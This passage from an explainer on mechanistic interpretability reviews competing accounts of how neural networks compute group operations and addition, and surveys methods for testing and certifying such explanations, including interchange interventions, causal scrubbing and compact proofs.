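| Permutations of six objects | 9.0% | 4.95 · 10⁻⁵ | 2.66 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Even permutations of five objects | 10.3% | 1.94 · 10⁻⁵ | 5.28 · 10⁻⁷ |

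Chughtai and colleagues conclude that all the networks use their algorithm, and that keeping only its terms doesn't affect performance. That holds for the other five groups but not for modular addition, the task the explanation was generalised from. There the loss rose several hundredfold or more. In transformers trained on addition modulo 118, it rose from 1.73 · 10⁻⁷ to 0.255.

The small shares in the second column are about what we should expect from neurons that don't multiply. In a simple ReLU neuron, the wave in a + b accounts for about 10.9% of the variance. Transformers trained on the two addition tasks averaged about 17%. Attention may have raised the share by computing extra products, though a constant in the pre-activation could also raise it.

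The choice of representations varied between random seeds. Over 50 runs on permutations of five objects, most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard, but some learned more. They consistently learned the sign first. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, but the networks often learned 5×5 ones. The networks also preferred the standard representation to the sign-standard, which is the standard matrix multiplied by the sign and so has the same size. The researchers concluded that networks share a family of solutions, but that studying one network won't reveal which of these another will use.

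### Following the objects

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They concluded that the networks work out which cosets the answer belongs to. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

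The researchers' first clue was a neuron whose input from each permutation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup. They then checked every neuron against every subgroup (permutations of five objects have 156). For more than 99.2% of neurons, the cosets of some subgroup accounted for part of the variation in the input. For the vast majority, the input hardly varied within each coset.

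Three objects are enough to show how such a neuron works. Suppose it detects whether ab puts object X in third place. First b moves X to some place, and then a moves the object in one of the places to third. X ends up third exactly when these two places are the same. If the three places have the values 1, 0 and −1, the neuron can take the value of the place from which a moves an object to third and subtract the value of the place where b put X. The result is 0 only if X ends up third.

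After ReLU, the neuron is active only when the difference is positive, so when it is active, X cannot be in third place. Another neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative differences. The output weights give higher scores to arrangements that the active neurons have not ruled out, and with enough neurons only one arrangement is left.

When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't concentrate on cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

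### Why the evidence fits both explanations

Either account would explain why the network concentrates on a few representations. In the 3×3 matrices, the third column shows where Z ends up, so any list of values that depends only on Z's final place is a weighted sum of that column's three entries. If the weights add up to 0, as 1, 0 and −1 do, the list lies entirely within the standard representation. A neuron that responds to cosets would therefore pass the test for using that representation even if the network stored no matrices.

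The two accounts also give matching logits. In the matrix account, the trace for c is the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place. In the coset account, the score for c is the number of cosets that contain both c and ab, which is the same number. Using the standard representation instead of the 3×3 matrices subtracts 1 from every score, which doesn't change the probabilities. Stander and colleagues proved that the two scores are also related for some other subgroups.

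Ablating a representation can't separate the accounts either, because it removes the coset information along with the matrix entries. The two descriptions are even closer for the 3×3 matrices. The entry of M(ab) in row 3 and column 1 is 1 if a fills the third place from the place where b put X, and 0 otherwise. The coset neuron detects the same condition. So part of the disagreement is about whether comparing two places counts as multiplying matrices.

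The coset account still explains some evidence that the matrix account doesn't predict. A neuron could use any mixture of the 16 entries in a standard matrix for five objects, but most networks used mixtures that were constant on cosets. The output weights of neurons that responded to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.814. For neurons linked only by related subgroups, which often share a representation, the correlation was −0.002. These findings show structure that Chughtai and colleagues missed, but they don't rule out that the neurons together produce M(ab).

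### Interventions that didn't separate them

Stander and colleagues also tested for a coset mechanism by altering the networks. If the networks use one, reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should do no harm, because values that cancel would still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin performance. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then detect every non-zero difference. Adding noise with a positive average should do more damage than adding noise with a negative average, because it activates neurons that should be at zero.

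All these predictions were right. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53, reported in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroup whose cosets a network could use, which leaves only the approximate cosets described earlier.

| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Loss, permutations | Accuracy, addition | Loss, addition |
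|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 · 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 · 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign for a only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 · 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

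Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the absolute-value result, which had looked like especially strong evidence because Stander and colleagues saw no reason for it in the matrix account. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. If the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, replacing ReLU with the absolute value just doubles the logits. Doubling them lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right, whatever its algorithm.

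### A third account, with guarantees

Wu and colleagues agree with both earlier teams about individual neurons, but argue that neither explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account leaves the ReLU step unexplained. In the coset account, many choices of values would cancel for the right pairs, but some would also nearly cancel for wrong pairs, giving poor answers.

Wu and colleagues start from the corners of the triangle. The 2×2 matrices only move these corners onto one another, and a set of vectors with this property is what they call a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. For five objects, the ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's values for the cosets are the positions of the ρ-set's vectors along a line. For the triangle, a line parallel to one side gives positions in the ratio 1, 0, −1. All the neurons for a representation use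 the same line, and each ordered pair of vectors has its own neuron or group of neurons.

With three objects there are nine pairs, one for each object and each final place. We can add up the neurons' contributions for the earlier example, where ab is YZX, and compare them with the traces of the 2×2 matrices:

| Answer c | Objects in the right place | Trace score | ρ-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YZX (right) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
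| ZYX | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XZY | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| YXZ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ZXY | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| XYZ | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both methods choose the right answer, but they score wrong answers differently. The trace depends only on how many objects c puts in the right place. The ρ-set score also depends on how strongly the active neurons rule out the other placements. YXZ scores poorly because it puts X in second place, where the mismatch is largest.

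The difference also gives a rough check on the 2023 network. For five objects, we calculate that the trace can explain at most 57% of the variance in the scores of a single five-vector circuit of this kind. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the trace explains about 79% of the logit variance that the sign leaves unexplained. That network may therefore have used more than one line, as some networks in the later study did.

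To test their account, Wu and colleagues used it to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy, similar to the error bound for pizza networks. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. By symmetry, this network has the same margin for every pair of inputs, so checking one pair is enough. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must give the correct answer.

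Researchers trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The program took an average of 0.75 seconds to check each network, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the network on every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but its guarantee was close to 0% for about half. In many of the networks with low guarantees, the neurons didn't share a single line or some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks without these faults.

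A similar program based on the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. That doesn't refute the account, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic. The successful guarantees are stronger evidence than this failure, because a program can't certify a network's accuracy by assuming that the explanation is right.

The new account also explains why networks tend to learn the standard representation rather than the sign-standard one. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the sign-standard representation has 10, so a complete circuit needs 100.

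### Predicting the representation before training

Later theoretical work addresses why training leads to representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses the training of networks on arbitrary finite groups using a generalised Fourier transform. *Learning words in groups* (2025) applies representations to longer expressions in a, b and their inverses, such as aba⁻¹, and finds that the amount of data needed depends on the group, the expression and the width of the network.

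In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used group representations to predict where the embeddings would end up. They looked for subspaces that respect the symmetry of the group's table and distinguish all the group's elements. For permutations of five objects, the smallest such subspaces have 16 of the 120 dimensions. There are two of them, one for the standard representation and one for the sign-standard representation.

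When they confined the embeddings to one of these subspaces, the median network generalised after 150 updates instead of 64,050. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size never fitted their training data. Confining the embeddings to the sign representation should limit accuracy to 1 in 60, because 60 permutations share each sign. Ten networks trained this way each got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, the number Jeong and colleagues had calculated.

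In the 20 networks that trained without interference, most of the embedding ended up in the standard representation's subspace, with a median share of 90.5%. Jeong and colleagues don't know why the networks always favored this representation despite the tie, but it's possibly because it needs fewer neurons.

These results support the claim that representations matter for learning, but they don't favour any of the three algorithms, because all three can work with embeddings in the same subspace. Embeddings built from a full set of cosets also removed the delay, because they contain the standard representation. The method is less specific for modular addition, where all 56 frequencies tie when p = 113.

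Jeong and colleagues also describe the delay before generalisation as a search that ends when the network finds the right subspace. Their runs support only a weaker version of this claim. When the networks generalised, the median share of the embedding in the subspace was 54.5%, and eight of the 20 networks never exceeded 58% but still generalised fully. Those eight may have used additional representations, as some networks did in the 2023 experiments.

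## Do language models add this way?

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but the last digit of the answer is the sum modulo 10. A language model adding 36 and 59 could therefore use circles to find the last digit, but it would need another way to find the rough size of the answer.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found evidence of this division in models trained on text. They mainly studied GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion weights) after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of held-out problems right. The model has a single token for each number up to 520, so they could take the Fourier transform of its logits over the numbers, as Nanda and colleagues had done for a small network.

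Researchers who study language models usually describe waves by their period, the distance from one crest to the next. In GPT-2-XL, the short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, in both the embeddings and the later layers' contributions to the logits. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers, and long waves raised the logits of all numbers near 108.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long or the short waves from the layers' outputs, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards:

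| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

With the long waves filtered out of the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100. With the short waves filtered out of attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that attention does most of the modular addition and the MLP layers estimate the size of the answer. The results support the claim about the MLP layers well, but they don't establish the claim about attention, because they show only which layers write the last digit into the answer. An attention head could be copying a digit that an earlier MLP layer worked out.

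The short waves seem to come from training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, it had no such waves and reached only 94.44% accuracy. The smaller GPT-2-small improved from 53.95% to 100% when they gave it fixed embeddings from a model trained on text. But according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models that learn addition from scratch also develop circles if their numbers span several tokens, because each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. With one token per number, whether circles develop depends on the optimiser.

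### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the stronger claim that language models add with the clock algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They describe a model's vector for the number a using nine values: a itself, and

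cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. (One of the nine values is always 0, because sin πa = 0 for every whole number a.)

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum a + b and saved its vector for a. They then ran it on a different sum, a′ + b, swapped in the saved vector and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. This method is called activation patching. They repeated it with simplified versions of the saved vector:

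| Vector swapped in for a′ | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| Complete saved vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix therefore recovers about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect, so the original's success isn't just due to having enough coefficients. Deleting the helix from the vector did about as much damage as deleting the whole vector. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the circles to add. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the vectors also contain structure that the helix misses.

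On Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, with a little help from attention.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits.

A clock with these circles would tend to make errors of 10. If all four circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 4 and an answer that is off by 1 scores 1.12. An answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, because it differs from the right answer only on the circle of period 100. The line has to rule out answers that are 90 or more away. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

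Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights they couldn't inspect. Every wrong answer they recorded was off by a multiple of 10. But any method that finds the last digit more reliably than the size of the answer, such as a memorised table of last digits, would make such errors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because a line isn't precise enough. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add. This method got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. For numbers from 0 to 99, that R² leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number, which is enough to make most sums wrong.

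### The step that combines the helices

The evidence for the third step is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b fits GPT-J's vectors at the last token well, and that replacing those vectors with the fitted helix restores much of the model's behaviour. But the helix is built from a + b, so it already contains the answer, as in some of the tests on small networks. The result shows that GPT-J represents the sum on circles, but not how it computes the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition formulas but say they couldn't isolate that calculation.

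The researchers also found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. They fitted the pre-activation of each of these neurons with linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real values with these fits, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

In layers 14 to 18, the fits depend mainly on the separate terms for a and b, so these neurons could work like the simple neurons in small networks. The fits can't establish this, because they allow several periods in one neuron and include terms in a + b.

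Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, report clearer signs of multiplication in a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The network receives pictures of two letters and has to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. It's a one-layer transformer, and it grokked when each letter had a single fixed picture.

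At the position of the answer, the neurons' pre-activations consisted mostly of products of waves in a and b, and the separate waves had almost disappeared. The researchers then measured the pre-activations along directions associated with pictures of the right answers. With x short for w_1 a and y for w_1 b, one of these measurements was close to

138,910 cos x · cos y − 139,849 sin x · sin y,

which is almost exactly a multiple of cos(x + y). The angle-addition formulas explained between 87% and 96% of the variance in the eight measurements.

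These products appear before the neurons apply their non-linear function, so the neurons can't have created them. Kim and colleagues attribute them to attention. The network is therefore a better candidate for a clock than the transformers with simple neurons. However, the high percentages apply only to the chosen directions, not to everything the neurons receive.

With 256 pictures of each letter, the network grokked only after the researchers added a layer of neurons before the attention. It then did its arithmetic early in the 50 denoising steps. If the researchers swapped in a wrong letter early, the network could correct it, but from step 20 onwards it never did. The periodic structure in the pre-activations faded over the same steps.

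This diffusion model is closer to a practical system than the original transformer is, because it has to recognise varied inputs and generate a picture. But its only task is modular addition, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism carries over to other tasks, so it can't fill the gap in the evidence from GPT-J.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each make some answers a little more likely, rather than a single algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

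In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to answer most prompts. One of them was active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, for example, it raised the logits of the right answer, 158, and nearby numbers. Other neurons responded to features such as whether a number was even. The right answer gets the highest logit because more of these small contributions raise it than raise any other number.

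The researchers drew up a list of such patterns by looking at the neurons, then used a program to match neurons to patterns. A neuron counted as a match if the overlap between the prompts that most activated it and those the pattern predicted met a threshold of 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts.

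These ablations show that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but that would also be true of neurons that implement the clock algorithm. Suppose a neuron's activation is a wave in a + b with period 5, peaking at multiples of 5. Nikankin and colleagues could count it as a rule that detects multiples of 5, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could count it as reading a circle. For neurons like this, the two accounts describe the same behaviour in different terms.

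The main disagreement is over whether these neurons form a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism, and some of the patterns they found don't look like waves. A wave of period 100 that peaks for results between 150 and 180 would also peak between 50 and 80, so a neuron that responds only to the higher range must also depend on something else.

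The two teams may disagree partly because they focused on different models. Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama3-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly studied GPT-J. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b affected the answer less than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms. They also accept that the clock could be one of several methods working together. The teams therefore disagree most about GPT-J, whose arithmetic Nikankin and colleagues also attributed to heuristics.

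The accounts also differ on how the ability develops. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from update 23,000, when it could already do arithmetic well, to update 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign of the switch from an earlier method seen in grokking, though a switch could have happened earlier in training.

### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 and found two paths. One produced an estimate of the sum, near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum should end in 5. Only 95 fitted both results. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, instead of the two paths they had found.

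They traced the paths through a substitute network built from features, patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside sums. For example, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the feature affects the last digit.

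These two paths fit the other studies well. The estimate plays the same role as Zhou and colleagues' long waves, or as the helix's line and its circle of period 100. The last-digit path plays the same role as the shorter periods. How the model finds the last digit is still in dispute. A lookup table needs an entry for each pair of digits, whereas angle addition uses the same rule for every pair. The evidence from Claude favours a table, but the substitute network was trained to keep few features active at once, so it may have split one smooth response into many narrow ones.

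*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still lists heuristics, two paths, geometric representations and symbolic pattern matching as competing explanations. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports evidence, confirmed with interventions, that different digit positions have separate circuits. That result fits the division between last digit and rough size, but it doesn't show whether any one digit is computed with a table or a clock.

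### Circles in newer models

Later work has found periodic representations in many more models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that sinusoidal probes can recover numbers from the activations of six models from three families. The numbers appeared in ordinary sentences, so these representations aren't limited to arithmetic prompts. But the probes don't test whether the models use them.

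*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) looked for periodic features in recent open models, including two gpt-oss models, gemma-4-26b and qwen3.6-35b, on a task that involved counts. Waves of period 10 could be read near the end of every model, but only two models had waves that fit better than a smooth representation of size would predict. Based on interventions, the paper concludes that the periodic and digit features correlate with the answer but don't cause it, except for one set of digit features in gemma-4-26b. Counting isn't addition, so these findings don't contradict the patching results for GPT-J.

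*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) offers the closest comparison with the original task. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months, which require addition modulo 24, 7 and 12. A clock like the small networks' would add directly on a circle with 24, 7 or 12 positions. Llama instead computes the ordinary sum using Fourier features suited to base 10, then converts it. Asked which month comes six months after August, it would first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

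The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons that write to Fourier features of different periods, and found that the model reuses them across all three subjects. Periodic features contribute to addition in this model, but it doesn't solve modular addition in one step as the small transformers do. The researchers don't claim that other models work the same way.

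## Can any test settle which algorithm a network runs?

Much of the evidence in the disputes over clocks, cosets and heuristics fits more than one account. Ordinary inputs rarely distinguish two algorithms, because both give the right answers. Most experiments that could distinguish them therefore alter the network's internal signals.

### Swapping signals between inputs

One alteration of this kind is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the donor, and saves the activations of one part of the network. They then run the network on a second input, the base, with the saved activations swapped into that part. If the part holds a certain quantity in the proposed algorithm, the network should give the same answer as the algorithm would if it ran on the base with the donor's value for that quantity. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines *interchange intervention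 accuracy* as the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The activation patching experiment in GPT-J used a similar swap but measured the rise in one logit.

Only some swaps can distinguish the clock from the pizza. We can see this by calculating what idealised versions of the two would do, though this is not a published experiment. Let p = 7. In the clock network, attention has already done the multiplying, so the signal that reaches the neurons from the circle at k = 1 is the point for a + b. In the pizza network, that signal is the midpoint between the points for a and b.

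Suppose the base is 5 + 4 and the donor is 1 + 2. If we replace the whole signal, both networks answer 3, because everything the neurons receive comes from the donor. The same would happen with any other pair of inputs, so we can't use this swap to tell which algorithm a network uses.

Now let the donor be 0 + 2, which has the same answer as 5 + 4, and replace only the first coordinate of the signal:

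| Input | Clock signal | Clock answer | Pizza signal | Pizza answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | (−0.223, 0.975) | 2 | (−0.562, −0.704) | 2 |
| 0 + 2 | (−0.223, 0.975) | 2 | (0.389, 0.487) | 2 |
| 5 + 4, first coordinate from 0 + 2 | (−0.223, 0.975) | 2 | (0.389, −0.704) | 5 |

The clock network has the same signal for both sums, so the swap changes nothing. In the pizza network, the two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, and mixing their coordinates gives a point at 298.9°. Doubling that angle gives 237.8°, which is closest to the answer 5, at 257.1°. Making the same swap on all three circles also changes the pizza network's answer to 5.

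A real network's failure to behave like the clock here would be evidence against the version in which attention does all the multiplying. It wouldn't establish the pizza algorithm, because neurons that receive separate waves for a and b would also fail to behave like the clock. The researcher would also have to find the two coordinates among hundreds of pre-activations. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this limitation more generally: researchers must choose which matches between algorithm and network to test, and if they choose badly they may miss structure that is there.

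### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test a hypothesis about a network using only swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for a given part of the network, so the researcher replaces that part's activations with those from a randomly chosen interchangeable input. The procedure works back from the output and, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), intervenes on every connection in the network. The researcher then compares the average loss after these swaps with the original loss. A significant rise indicates that the hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect, according to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025).

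How much we can learn from this test depends on how finely the hypothesis divides the network. Suppose the hypothesis is that the neurons' input depends only on a + b, as in the idealised clock. We can then replace the whole input for 5 + 4 with the input for 6 + 3. The network will respond exactly as it normally does to 6 + 3, which also has the answer 2. Averaged over the whole addition table, the loss will not change, whatever algorithm the network uses, so even a lookup table would pass.

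A finer hypothesis treats each circle as a separate part, so each can receive its signal from a different sum. For example, the signal could come from 6 + 3 at k = 1, from 0 + 2 at k = 2 and from 5 + 4 at k = 3. This wouldn't affect a clock network. In a pizza network, all three pizza factors would be 0.223, because each sum's two points are nearly opposite on the circle that receives its signal. The margin would fall from 1.52 to 0.78. The network would still answer 2, but if it normally gives very confident answers, a few cases with such small margins would account for most of the average loss and raise it sharply.

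*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes a set of axioms for judging whether an interpretation is valid and applies them to two networks. One is the modular-addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues interpreted in 2023. The other, which the paper interprets itself, decides whether five true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy ten conditions, each involving two of the variables. The paper presents evidence that both interpretations satisfy the axioms. This supports the 2023 account of modular addition, but a rival account might satisfy the same axioms.

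### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how often rival explanations pass the same tests, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They began with XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of modular addition. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

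First they looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's neurons and connections. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. Then they listed the interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

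They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could carry out each algorithm's steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. That count excludes any match that merely restricted a broader one to fewer activation values.

A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is the sum of its two inputs, so it is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, but if we raise the threshold to 1.5, it computes AND.

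Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

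Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list every circuit in it, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. The problem can therefore also occur in networks with more than a handful of neurons.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible when both place the same algorithm but in different neurons. A pizza network with a hundred neurons for one circle might work with many different subsets, and few researchers would call each subset a separate algorithm. Some of the explanations can also be true together. For example, the neuron described above contains enough information for both OR and AND.

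A more serious problem is that two different algorithms can both perfectly match one network, as was found for a network that computes XOR. A perfect score for the clock algorithm therefore wouldn't by itself rule out a perfect score for another algorithm. But XOR has only four possible inputs, whereas an explanation of the network with p = 113 has to fit 12,769, so a false match is much less likely.

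### Ranking explanations, or keeping several

If several explanations pass the same test, we can compare them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) wrote *Evaluating Explanations* partly in response to the dispute between the matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks. They draw on the philosophy of science to list explanatory virtues, which they regard as signs that an explanation is likely to be true. Besides accuracy, these include simplicity, success on new data, and the ability to explain many observations together.

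Another virtue on their list is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where the first term measures how well E predicts the data and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. The plain pizza formula would probably fail this test in the network that Yip and colleagues studied. Adding one term for the accompanying circles would make the formula slightly longer but should improve its fit considerably.

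The virtues can also conflict. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem unifies different networks well, but it predicts too little to rate well on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call precision. They accept that such trade-offs may exist and that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, selecting the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

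The simplest account of a trained network also may not be the most accurate. The 2023 ablations that lowered the loss showed that the real transformer was messier than the formulas fitted to it.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a stricter standard than interchange intervention accuracy, which tests the neurons that a researcher has matched to the algorithm but can leave out the rest. Under the full theory of causal abstraction, an explanation would have to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. For modular addition, that would mean explaining neurons like the 79 that Nanda and colleagues couldn't fit well.

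The alternative is to accept several explanations. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is adequate if it lets us predict or control the network, even if another does this equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute over swaps that may activate pathways a network doesn't normally use. Defenders of these swaps replied that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network, even if they misdescribe how it normally works.

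This view is reasonable when explanations agree about every experiment anyone wants to run, but the clock and pizza accounts predict different failures when only one circle is left and different results for the one-coordinate swap above.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method behind the error bound for the ReLU layer and the guarantees for permutation networks. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to write a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number, then proves that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy low, but it can't make the guarantee false.

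Gross and colleagues judge the result by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and by how much computation the program needs. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee, but it takes the most computation and requires no understanding of the network. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no computation. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a high accuracy with little computation.

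They tested this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and no layer of neurons. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and it copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually gets the highest logit. The networks average 99.92% accuracy.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. One program checks only sequences containing at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it must be right on the others too. Faster programs also use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. These are some of the average results:

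| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also approximate the path around attention | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

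Regrouping terms matters because the faster programs find the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. Moving everything that depends on the largest number into one part before taking the minimums gives the correct total.

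The guarantees depend partly on how good the explanation is. Several of the faster programs assume that the attention scores follow one simple pattern, and they gave higher guarantees for networks that fit the pattern more closely. But the programs in the last two rows of the table use the same approximation and give very different guarantees, so a low guarantee may be due to a weak proof rather than a wrong explanation. A high guarantee also doesn't show that the explanation is complete, since the 95% guarantee needed only a little understanding of the network.

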